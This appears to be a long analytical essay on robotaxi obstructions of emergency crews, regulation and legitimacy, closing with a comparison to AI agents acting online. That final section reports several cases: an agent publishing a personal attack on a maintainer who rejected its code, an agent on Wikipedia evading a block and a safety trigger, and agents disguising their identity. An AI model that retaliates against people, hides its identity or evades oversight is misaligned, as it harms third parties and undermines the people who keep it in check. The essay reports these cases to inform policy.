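The weakness of this approach is that someone has to choose the constraints. Koopman and Widen list the loss of public transport passengers among their safety concerns, and a definition that wide could make almost any grievance about robotaxis a safety issue. A strict constraint can also lead to deaths. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, keeping its cars off the road until they never block a fire engine would lead to hundreds more injury crashes. Any safety assessment should include delays to emergency crews, but regulators still have to weigh them against the crashes the cars prevent.

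Teoh and colleagues report results that favor Waymo, but they warn that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a service "safe". The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a careful human driver would be a harder standard to beat.

### How a falling rate can mean more blocked streets

The number of obstructions in a city is the miles driven multiplied by the obstructions per mile. The figures below are invented to show how the total and the rate per mile can move in opposite directions.

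| Invented year | Miles driven per month | Obstructions per million miles | Obstructions per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 3 million | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 8 million | 5 | 40 |

By the third year, the company has cut its rate of obstructions by 75%, but the fire department encounters twice as many obstructions. The company's cars have improved even though the fire department's problem has become worse.

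Waymo had 4,488 cars in November 2026 and hopes to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. If each car keeps driving the same distance, obstructions per mile would have to fall by about 78% to keep the national total level. Some of the new cars would go to new cities, so the total in San Francisco might rise more slowly.

Even the total doesn't fully capture the burden on a city, because 20 cars stuck on the same evening can close a neighborhood, while 20 stuck on different nights are a nuisance. It also doesn't account for robotaxis replacing some trips by human drivers, who block fire engines too. But Teoh and colleagues point out that the safety benefit could shrink or even reverse if robotaxis add traffic.

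There is little real data on whether outside interventions have made driverless fleets safer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares the number of reported autonomous vehicle incidents with the rate per mile driven. The number rose slightly and the rate fell slightly, but neither trend was statistically significant. The rate also divides incidents from several states by miles driven only in California.

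San Francisco's own records don't show whether outside interventions have made driverless fleets safer, either. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) quotes Mariano Elias of the fire department, who said in July that the department had 31 internal documents about such incidents. He gave no dates for them, so comparing that number with the 55 reports the department had by August 2023 can't show a trend. In the same report, Mayor Lurie said the city had "seen improvements over the last couple of years". He may be right, but he cited no figures. The DMV's new immobilization reports may eventually provide enough evidence to tell.

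### Did complaints change the software?

We can credit outsiders with an improvement only if we know that they complained about a particular failure, that the company changed its software in response, and that the failure then became rarer. Usually only the complaint is public. Companies also learn about failures from their own logs, so a fix that follows a complaint might have happened anyway.

Waymo's recalls have covered its whole fleet, so researchers can't compare cities where the cars changed with cities where they didn't. California's emergency rules allow a better comparison because they apply in only one state. If Texas and Arizona collected the same data on obstructions, researchers could check whether the rate fell faster in California after July 2026.

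Federal regulators have forced at least one fix after complaints. After several drivers rear-ended Cruise's cars, NHTSA began investigating the cars in 2023 for braking too hard. According to the California Assembly, the agency closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall. By then Cruise had not run driverless cars in California for ten months, so the fix came too late to protect drivers there.

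San Francisco's firefighters have a more direct route to the companies. Elias told ABC7 San Francisco that officers send their reports to a deputy chief, who collects them and meets the companies. But he also said fire engines end up "nose to nose" with Waymo cars that detect the siren and stop. A Cruise car held up Engine 12 in a similar way in April 2022, and a Waymo car blocked a fire truck on Roanoke Street a year later. Four years of reports have not eliminated this failure, though they may have made it less common.

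Outsiders' influence is clearest when a city sends a company the location of a fire and the company's cars avoid it, since there is little doubt that the message kept them away. But each message affects only that emergency and doesn't help the software recognize the next fire. The first avoidance zones in Austin, in March 2026, were also too small.

### The power cut and the Fourth of July

In August 2023, a line of Cruise cars stalled in San Francisco, apparently because a concert had overloaded the phone network. Koopman and Widen then asked what would happen if an earthquake cut communications or put out the traffic lights. The power failure of December 2025 partly answered their question. Waymo had prepared its cars to cross junctions with dead lights, but it had not prepared for so many cars to request confirmation from its staff at once.

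The 1,593 stops that Waymo recorded on the day of the blackout don't appear in its published safety figures, which count only crashes. Waymo has since updated its software for blackouts, though it had its own reasons to do so. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the update would work in another large blackout until one happens.

A traffic jam caused the next mass stranding, so an update for dead traffic lights did not help. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck after a fireworks display near the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). One car carrying passengers drove over a lit firework, but nobody reported any injuries.

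Waymo was one of several causes of the July 4th gridlock in San Francisco. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Uber wrote a letter blaming Waymo's cars for several key obstructions. Uber competes with Waymo for passengers in the city, so it has a reason to emphasize Waymo's part. The crowds were also larger than expected, and many people had driven their own cars. The stranded Waymo cars clearly made the jam harder to break up, but it is uncertain how much of it they caused.

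In December, the mayor had contacted Waymo's chief executive. This time he approached the state about what could be done, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026). California's emergency geofencing rules had taken effect three days before the fireworks, but they don't cover planned events, so the city could hardly have used them in advance to limit how many robotaxis came.

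San Francisco may also try to charge companies a fee each time an autonomous vehicle impedes an emergency response or causes a false emergency report. In July, the city attorney was drafting the law for Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors. A company with a growing fleet would pay more in total unless its incident rate fell fast enough to offset the growth.

### The federal warning

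Four days after the fireworks, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders over the previous several months. It promised to meet the companies by the end of July to hear their solutions, and to use its enforcement powers against any that failed to deal with significant safety problems.

The letter shows that NHTSA, the national regulator, knew about incidents like those in San Francisco and Austin and took them seriously. But NHTSA did not say how many incidents it had counted or how far the cars had driven, so readers can't tell from the letter whether the pattern reflects worse performance, a larger fleet or more complete reporting.

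NHTSA's letter also comes close to Koopman and Widen's view of safety. In it, the agency called a car that cannot safely interact with first responders "a danger to the general public", whether or not it hits anyone. Koopman and Widen think engineering standards need new definitions because companies will otherwise interpret safety in whatever way costs them least. The letter suggests that a regulator willing to enforce a broader interpretation can insist on it without waiting for new definitions.

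By early December, NHTSA did not appear to have published any results of the meetings. Its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, mentions work on national performance standards for autonomous vehicles and on the first major federal safety guidance for their developers since 2017, but it lists both as already under way, so the letter can't have prompted them. A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the federal government was developing requirements for how the cars behave on the road, to address such mishaps. The letter itself imposed no binding requirements, but such requirements could change the design of robotaxis in every state.

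### The freeway order

Waymo's freeway driving in California is the best test of whether outside pressure leads to lasting fixes. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that the company paused freeway driving in May 2026 after several of its cars had entered sections closed for construction. One passenger had posted on social media that a Waymo car "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. In June the company filed a recall report that described more than a dozen such incidents.

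Waymo's recall covered nearly 4,000 vehicles. According to KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026), the new software improved how the cars recognized road scenes and chose routes. Waymo returned to freeways in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles at the end of July.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV found Waymo's earlier measures had not fixed "recurrent incursions" into construction zones.

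The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, six days after the Burlingame incident. The order covers Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The company can still test on freeways with a trained specialist at the wheel.

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide, although California's authority ends at the state line. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin among the places that had freeway service. A California regulator therefore changed how robotaxis operated in Texas, where cities have no power to restrict them.

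Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said nobody was hurt on Route 101. In earlier disputes, it had cited its 95% reduction in serious crashes. That figure and the IIHS results cover only surface streets, so neither measures how safe Waymo's cars are on freeways.

The November incidents show that the summer's update did not solve the problem, though it may still have helped. Waymo has not published enough about its freeway driving to compare the rate of incursions before and after the update, and the three cars near Burlingame may have made the same mistake at the same closure. The DMV had good reason to act without knowing the rate, since a single car at freeway speed could kill a road worker.

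Keeping the cars off freeways is more certain to work than a software update, because a car that isn't on a freeway can't enter a freeway construction zone. But it may shift some of the risk to city streets, which now carry some trips that would have used a freeway. The cars meet more pedestrians there and are more likely to get in the way of a fire engine. There is no public evidence yet on whether obstructions on those streets have increased.

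The order will remain in force until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but has set no timetable. By early December, neither the DMV nor Waymo appeared to have announced a return. Waymo needs the DMV's agreement this time, whereas in July it decided for itself when its software was ready for the freeway.

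## What makes a deployment legitimate to people who never agreed to it?

If Waymo's figures are right and its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, a San Francisco resident who has never ridden in one is probably safer with them around. That resident may still want to know who decided to put the cars on the street, and whether the neighbors' views counted. These are questions about legitimacy, or whether a decision or system is rightful. Public acceptance doesn't settle them, since residents may put up with a fleet only because they can't stop it, and officials can license a popular service unfairly.

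### A say, a fair process and good results

Much of the relevant theory comes from debates about the European Union, whose institutions make decisions for people who often feel far removed from them. San Francisco residents are in a similar position with the state agencies that license robotaxis.

*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) sets out three grounds of legitimacy. The first two come from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf. Input legitimacy depends on whether people can take part in politics and whether the government responds to them. Output legitimacy depends on whether its policies work. Schmidt adds throughput legitimacy, which concerns the quality of the process that turns people's demands into decisions. She describes good process as government "with" the people, adding to Abraham Lincoln's government by the people and for the people.

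Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge a process by four criteria: accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. Accountability requires officials to report what they did, discuss it and face possible sanctions. Fairness, meaning equal enforcement of the rules, also matters.

Schmidt and Wood argue that a careful process can't make up for a policy that fails or that people had no part in, but a bad process can cast doubt on a policy that works. For example, a company that hides its data gives people a reason to doubt its crash rate, even if the rate is excellent. In their view, process differs in this way from participation and good results, which political theorists often assume can make up for each other.

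Scharpf also describes legitimacy as relational rather than a fixed trait of a policy. If so, the same permit could be legitimate to most Californians and illegitimate to people on a street where the cars keep getting stuck.

### How do robotaxis measure up?

Californians had only an indirect say in robotaxis. They elect the legislators who gave the state's agencies their powers, and the governor who appoints the public utilities commissioners. Scharpf (1998) points out that a purely input-based view of legitimacy can require either the widest possible agreement among the people affected or the support of a majority. Robotaxis in San Francisco clearly lacked wide agreement. Whether they had majority support depends on whether the relevant majority is that of the city, whose elected leaders objected, or that of the state, whose officials had the legal power to decide. The legislature has since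 responded to the cities by passing AB 1777 and SB 1246, which improves the state's record on input legitimacy.

The process was the weakest part of the case for legitimacy in 2023. The companies kept important data confidential, and the fire chief's testimony did not formally count in the decision. The rules also treated drivers unequally, since police could ticket a human driver for a moving violation but not a driverless car. New reporting rules help with transparency, though the public has not yet seen most of the reports. Texas had even less of a process before 2026, because no agency had to hear objections.

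Waymo's crash record is the best argument for its service. But most of that evidence came after the commission voted in August 2023, when it could not yet compare the cars with human drivers. The later record is a good reason to let Waymo keep operating, but it doesn't show that the commission had enough evidence when it voted. The commission approved Cruise on the same day, for much the same reasons.

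### Did anyone consent to the experiment?

Many San Franciscans told the commission that nobody had asked for their consent. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* analyzes 325 public comments the commission received between February 2020 and August 2023. Some commenters called themselves "guinea pigs" or "lab rats", and one objected to being "an unwilling participant in their beta testing". Another pointed out that the people in danger would receive "zero compensation" if the technology succeeded.

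The complaint that bystanders never agreed to a deployment is based on the ethics of medical research. A volunteer in a drug trial learns the risks, can refuse to take part and can withdraw later. Robotaxi companies use public streets partly to discover what their software can't handle, but a pedestrian crossing in front of one of their cars has none of these protections.

*Mutual Benefit* (2024) argues that private companies that develop their products on public roads, at some risk to the public, owe the public an immediate benefit in exchange. It proposes access to the data that the companies' cars collect. Pedestrians would still have no choice about the risk, but they and their city would get something in return, and the data would help outsiders check the companies' claims.

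Nobody consents individually to other drivers either. Teenagers learn to drive on public roads, mostly for their own benefit, without asking pedestrians for permission. If every resident had to consent, any one of them could block a new bus.

This reply rebuts the demand for individual consent, but not for collective consent. Learner drivers practice under rules that elected legislators wrote, and police can ticket them. San Francisco wanted similar public control over robotaxis. A faulty software update can also cause thousands of cars to make the same mistake, whereas a learner's mistake involves one car.

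Supporters of robotaxis add that delay leads to preventable deaths. How much harm it does depends on how often human drivers crash. If a delay had kept Waymo from driving 10 million miles in San Francisco, and people had driven them instead, the published estimates imply between about six and 60 more injury crashes. Even six would be serious, and anyone who wants a slower process has to justify that harm.

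But a fair process doesn't have to stop the cars. San Francisco had asked for better data and gradual growth, which would have prevented far fewer miles of driving than a ban. A company that makes the argument from delay also needs evidence that its own cars are safer, or else any company could use the argument to avoid scrutiny.

Some commenters argued for robotaxis. A cyclist whom human drivers had hit twice welcomed cars that were "always paying attention". Another thought it made no sense to hold driverless cars to much higher standards than human drivers. These people had not consented individually either, but they thought the cars made them safer.

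The comments can't show how many residents held each view. People chose whether to write, they could read earlier comments first, and the study has no information on their age or income. The study's keyword count is also unreliable. It found no sentences about illegal driving, even though the study quotes five people describing it. It also found only one sentence praising the cars' safety, while the study quotes eight supportive comments.

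Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues later interviewed US residents who had encountered driverless cars on public roads. Their title quotes a remark, *It's just another car driving*, that contrasts sharply with "guinea pigs".

### What do surveys show?

Surveys reach people who would never write to a regulator. *Do first responders trust connected and automated vehicles (CAVs)?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2022 survey of emergency workers across the United States. Of the 1,049 people in the final sample, 3% trusted self-driving cars more than human drivers to pass an incident scene, and 86% did not.

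Many of these workers did not trust human drivers either. Some 43% had no trust at all in drivers passing an incident, and 59% had been struck or had a near miss. For self-driving cars, the share with no trust at all was 44%, but the workers answered that question as vehicle users rather than as emergency workers, so the two trust figures aren't directly comparable.

Lack of training may explain some of the distrust. Of those surveyed, 82% had received no safety training on connected or automated vehicles, and 68% recommended it. More than half also wanted every manufacturer's cars to respond to crews' commands in the same way. *A review of first responders and autonomous vehicles* (2025) suggests that distrust may come from too little training or from the cars' inability to make way for emergency vehicles. Training can teach a crew how to move a stuck car, but it won't prevent the car from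 getting stuck.

Liu and colleagues recruited through a responder safety organization, so their sample may be more worried about roadside danger than emergency workers in general. A large share of respondents were firefighters, and only about 6% came solely from law enforcement. Few respondents could have dealt with a robotaxi by July 2022, so most were judging a technology they knew mainly from the news.

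Pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh were more positive about autonomous vehicles. *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bedekar, 2025) analyzes a city survey that reportedly gathered more than 1,200 responses between March and June 2021. The average safety rating ranged from 3.49 out of 5 among people aged 55 to 64 to 4.09 among those aged 18 to 24. But the youngest group had only 33 people, and the published safety averages cover only 787 people. Bedekar also warns that the sample may not represent Pittsburgh, let alone other cities.

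Familiarity with technology was linked to more trust in one survey and less in the other. In Pittsburgh, car owners who were extremely familiar with technology gave an average rating of 4.02, compared with 2.83 for those not at all familiar with it. Bedekar therefore recommends public education. But emergency workers who were familiar with driver assistance or self-driving technology had roughly half the odds of trusting self-driving cars over human drivers. The questions differed, and neither survey can show that familiarity changed anyone's mind. Still, companies shouldn't assume that people who object to robotaxis would stop if they knew more.

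Both surveys measure trust in the vehicles, which is only part of legitimacy. A cyclist can believe that robotaxis are safe and still think the city should have had a vote. To learn how common that view is, researchers would have to survey a city where robotaxis are now part of ordinary traffic and ask residents who should decide whether to allow them.

### What the word "autonomous" leaves out

In *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles*, Tennant and Stilgoe (2021) dispute an assumption often made in the debate about consent, that a robotaxi is a self-contained machine that a city can let in or keep out. Between 2019 and 2021 they interviewed more than 50 people involved with the technology, including developers, academic researchers and policymakers.

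In public, the industry tends to present what Tennant and Stilgoe call a "narrative of autonomy", in which engineers give one car enough intelligence to handle the world as it is, then copy that car everywhere. One interviewee said this appeals to investors because a company could put billions into one car and then copy it at a cost of "essentially zero".

In private, the interviewees acknowledged that the cars depended on much more than their software. Tennant and Stilgoe call these dependencies "attachments". They include clear white lines, detailed maps, remote staff, the workers who label the data (such as a team of 100 in India) and the behavior of everyone else on the road.

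Developers disagreed about how to handle these attachments. Some expected to overcome them with more data, and others kept their cars to areas they had mapped in detail. A third group wanted to simplify the cars' surroundings, which could mean changing how people behave. One researcher said the work would be much easier "if people could agree to cross at zebra crossings". Another said that outlawing jaywalking for the cars' sake would mean doing "some pretty drastic things to people".

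Tennant and Stilgoe argue that the narrative of autonomy postpones public debate, because developers promise to get the technology working first and consider society later. By then, so much may depend on the technology that other people have to make up for its limits. Skeptics could be asked to accept "risks and other injustices" in return for better safety on average.

The case for giving outsiders a say is stronger if a robotaxi service works only because pedestrians, dispatchers and firefighters adapt to it. They are then contributing to the service as well as putting up with it.

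Autonomous cars' dependence on public support is not in itself an objection to them, since human drivers also need road markings and traffic police. Some of the warnings also look dated, because Waymo's cars now use ordinary streets without the safety drivers that most companies relied on in 2021. Public agencies have instead done much of the adapting. The public pays for the dispatchers who send Waymo the locations of fires and for Austin's log of incidents, and the price of a ride includes neither cost.

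Tennant and Stilgoe also criticize developers for treating public acceptance as another barrier to remove. Governments can do the same. A UK government policy paper, to which Stilgoe contributed, recommends fair and trustworthy regulation of self-driving vehicles to build public confidence, which "in turn will drive adoption and innovation". Fair regulation may well have that effect, but a process open to the public has to accept that people might hear the evidence and want fewer cars.

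### Who takes the blame?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses this as a metaphor for how the nearest human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control, while the technology keeps its reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers then blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the newspapers overlooked the people who designed the control room and the managers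 who put off repairs.

Elish finds a similar pattern in the coverage of Air France Flight 447, a highly automated airliner whose 2009 crash killed 228 people. The concept also applies to self-driving cars with someone at the wheel. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver faced possible manslaughter charges.

San Francisco's firefighters did not fit this description in 2023. They were not responsible for supervising the driverless cars and had no working controls, and city officials blamed the companies. Blame can also move from people to the machine, as when one crew backed its fire engine into a parked car and blamed a Cruise car for distracting them.

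The new emergency tools let firefighters and dispatchers intervene, which makes them easier to blame when they don't. After the shooting in Austin, Waymo attributed the small size of its avoidance zones partly to the city's messages. Under SB 1246, if a captain forgets to request a technician, the city may lose its case for the larger penalty. Nobody appears to have punished a crew or dispatcher for such a mistake yet, but the moral crumple zone could extend to emergency workers as they gain formal duties towards the cars.

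Emergency workers may also be quick to blame their own side. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan. They asked the staff to imagine a self-driving ambulance in which nobody on board needed to touch the wheel or pedals, and then to say who would be most responsible for a crash.

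| Most responsible for the crash | Ordinary driving | Emergency driving |
|---|---|---|
| The crew on board | 21 | 19 |
| The driving system or its manufacturer | 8 | 9 |
| The fire department | 5 | 6 |

The 18 people who chose the crew in both situations gave it about 85% of the responsibility on average. Perhaps they were applying a professional habit of holding the crew responsible for whatever its ambulance does.

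The study was small and the vehicle imagined, and only one of the 34 participants had ever ridden in a highly automated car. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi did not describe the crash or say whether the crew could have prevented it. An ambulance crew is also responsible for its own vehicle in a way that a firefighter is not responsible for a passing robotaxi. Still, the result suggests that public agencies should settle who is responsible for a failure before they give their staff new controls, because staff may otherwise accept blame that belongs to the manufacturer.

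### Does stepping in make the system more legitimate?

When a police officer drives a stalled robotaxi into a parking garage to let an ambulance through, the officer improves the service's results, which are one ground of its legitimacy. Commenters also repeatedly told California's regulators that they missed having a driver they could make eye contact with or yell at. An official who can reliably move the car may meet that need by giving them someone to turn to.

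An officer who steps in when a vehicle stalls can weaken accountability by not reporting it, because the service then looks more reliable than it is. Stepping in makes the deployment more tolerable right away, but makes it more legitimate only if someone records the failure and a person with power over the fleet has to respond.

A quiet street is not proof of legitimacy either. Residents may have stopped complaining because the cars improved, or because complaining achieved nothing.

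Frontline officials need checks of their own, because nobody elected them. One officer may smash a robotaxi's window after a few seconds while another waits ten minutes for the company, and there may be a passenger inside. California's geofencing messages carry a greater risk of abuse, because the company has to obey them. An officer could use them to keep robotaxis, which carry cameras, away from a police operation that the public has an interest in seeing. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but the law should not rely on every official's good intentions to prevent it.

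Requiring approval in advance would defeat the purpose of an emergency power. Cities could instead record who sent each message, why, and how long the zone lasted, and have someone outside the department review a sample. They could also publish the totals so that residents and companies can spot unusual patterns. Reviewers should judge a captain by what the captain knew at the time. Otherwise, crews will hesitate to act and the review will become another way of blaming the nearest human.

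State regulators have far more discretion than a fire captain, who can move a car or clear a few blocks for an hour. The DMV can take a whole fleet off the freeways. Its officials are unelected, as the captain is, but they usually have weeks to hear objections and explain their reasons, so the public can fairly expect much more of their process.

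## What carries over to AI agents acting online?

California's DMV can order robotaxis off the freeways because their operator needs a DMV permit, but most AI agents run without a permit. An agent combines a general-purpose AI model with software that gives it memory and tools, such as a web browser or an account on a coding site. Anyone with a computer and access to a model can start an agent.

The third parties did not choose the agent but have to deal with what it sends. They are often people who look after shared places on the internet. Maintainers of open-source software review changes that strangers propose, and volunteer editors check new articles on Wikipedia. Website owners pay for the servers that answer an agent's requests. Other people receive unsolicited messages, such as reports of security flaws in their software.

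### A rejected code change

In February 2026 an account named crabby-rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, describes the change as a response to a minor speed-improvement task labeled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, identified the account as an AI agent and rejected the change. The agent, also known as MJ Rathbun, then published a 1,100-word blog post attacking him by name.

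Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, so that volunteers don't have too much to review. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, adds that he had set this task aside for beginners. It had taken him longer to describe and measure the improvement than it would have taken to make the change himself, and he thought the effort was wasted on an agent. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

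GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, makes account activity public, so outsiders could reconstruct much of what the agent had done. Shambaugh found that it had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. He considered this good evidence that it was acting autonomously, but acknowledged that a person could still have ordered the post and left the software to do the rest.

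The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he said he had not initiated the post or read it before publication. He had given the agent a personality file in plain English that called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down. He had also rotated between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent did.

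Rejecting the agent's code kept it out of matplotlib, but the agent continued submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh began drafting his own account the same day, hoping to limit the damage to his reputation. About a quarter of the comments he saw still sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to the agent's blog.

The criticism reached the operator, who said he told the agent to "act more professional" when it reported negative feedback. But he left it running for six days after the attack, and there is no good evidence that his advice changed its behavior. The agent has since gone inactive on GitHub. Publicity probably contributed to that, since Shambaugh had asked the operator to shut it down, but the attack stayed online after the agent stopped.

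### Too many bug reports

Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and has perhaps 30 billion installations. For years the project paid people who found security flaws in curl. In May 2025 someone reported a flaw with what looked like a working demonstration. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, the report named a function that did not exist in curl and included a faked debugging session. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on it.

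People often submit such reports themselves after using AI to find the flaw and write the text, so not all of them come from autonomous agents. Stenberg's team has to check each claim either way.

The team ended the rewards on 1 February 2026. In March it returned to HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and the worthless reports had almost stopped, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). Asked what the project had done differently, Stenberg replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the rewards may also have driven away careless reporters, and the two changes came too close together for the timing to separate their effects. But better tools are the more likely reason that reports are now accurate and detailed.

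The team now has more work than before. In *ignore the slop* and other posts from 2026, Stenberg describes receiving more than one security report a day, about twice the 2025 rate. Reporters had used AI for all of the hundreds of reports that arrived within a few months. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had already confirmed a record 12 vulnerabilities. Stenberg usually works 50 hours a week or more, and his wife voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

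Even good reports take time to check. In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws, used it to scan curl. Its report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team took several hours to determine that one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

A robotaxi fleet can obstruct people less often per mile and still block more streets as it grows. Similarly, curl's bug reports improved on average while the total work of handling them increased. But curl's users also benefited, because AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in under a year. Stenberg rejects the advice to ignore AI-written reports because doing so would leave real flaws in place.

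Written policies may not help much either. In *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs*, a comment to other contributors to the volunteer-made map OpenStreetMap, Norman (2026) warned that policies help only "those willing to be helped". People who put no effort into a submission are unlikely to read the rules first. Norman also found that most AI-written code submissions passed the project's automatic tests, so enforcing those tests more strictly would not be enough.

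### An unapproved editor on Wikipedia

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers who review new articles recognized its writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account then posted that it was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude model. It ran on OpenClaw, the same agent software MJ Rathbun used.

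An editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped posting. Another editor blocked its account, but blocked accounts can usually still write on their own discussion pages. Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked on its discussion page what it was for. The agent replied at length and named its alleged operator.

An editor tried the string again, but this time it failed. The agent posted a complaint accusing the editor of harassment, partly for using the string, and then lost access to its discussion page too. The editor later searched the agent's public code and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

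Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* reports that the agent's blog called the original block "Fair". That doesn't show that the agent would have followed the rules if editors had let it back in. Editors stopped its work on Wikipedia, but it continued posting elsewhere.

On 20 March, Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule against using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The rule makes exceptions for editors who use a model to copyedit their own writing or to help translate an article into English (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*). The previous guideline had covered only articles that AI wrote from scratch.

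*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors joined the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed it, said that both people and AI agents were causing the problem. The agent TomWikiAssist may have made the rule seem more urgent, but it was probably not the main reason for the rule, because editors had argued about AI-written text for much longer.

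San Francisco's fire department had to persuade the state to restrict robotaxis, while Wikipedia's volunteers could write and enforce their own rule, though they have difficulty detecting agents. On 19 March, editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. The account had ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which make internet traffic appear to come from ordinary homes, and editors blocked it too. An agent that edits at a human pace and never identifies itself would be harder to find.

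### A shopping agent that Amazon tried to keep out

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, includes an optional agent that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorize the company's AI products to use its store. The law firm Ropes & Gray's analysis *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to give the agent an identifying "user-agent string", a label that a program sends with its requests to a website. Amazon could have used the label to recognize and block the agent. Amazon also alleges that Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

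Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI agent in November 2025, under federal and California laws against unauthorized access to computers. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's store, but a federal appeals court lifted that order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the judges' reasoning that when customers send the agent to Amazon, the customers, not Perplexity, are accessing Amazon's computers.

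This reasoning depends partly on how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's own machine, and the law firm WSGR advises companies with similar products to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents visit. A company whose agent runs entirely on the company's servers might therefore lose a similar case.

The judges limited their decision to the facts before them and set no general rule for AI agents, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left its ruling in place in September. Amazon's lawsuit can continue, but it has not yet changed how the agent behaves.

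The customers' side has a good argument. People normally choose their own browser, and a website that could make an unwelcome browser illegal might also exclude software that helps disabled people shop. Civil liberties groups opposed Amazon's broad interpretation of the law, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. Amazon also has a commercial interest in controlling how people shop in its store.

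But site owners have a legitimate interest in knowing what is using their servers. The ruling doesn't appear to stop Amazon from blocking the agent by technical means if Amazon can recognize it. Amazon can afford to build such defenses, but someone who runs a small website may have to rely on the agent's operator to be honest.

### How do the road tools compare with their online counterparts?

Several proposals would make agents easier to identify and stop. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines real-time monitoring, activity logs, and identifiers that would tell others they are dealing with an agent. Shambaugh wants rules that make an agent's owner traceable and its operator liable. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting affected people jointly decide whether an agent gets the computing power it needs to run.

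Many website owners already use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to avoid certain pages. Programs can ignore the request.

| On the road | Online today | Who must honor the online version | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's name on the car | A username, a voluntary disclosure or a user-agent string | Nobody in general, though a site can make disclosure a condition of use | Agent identifiers (Chan and colleagues) |
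| A company contact who must answer within 30 seconds | A message to the agent's account, or a public appeal for its owner | Nobody | Traceable owners and liable operators (Shambaugh) |
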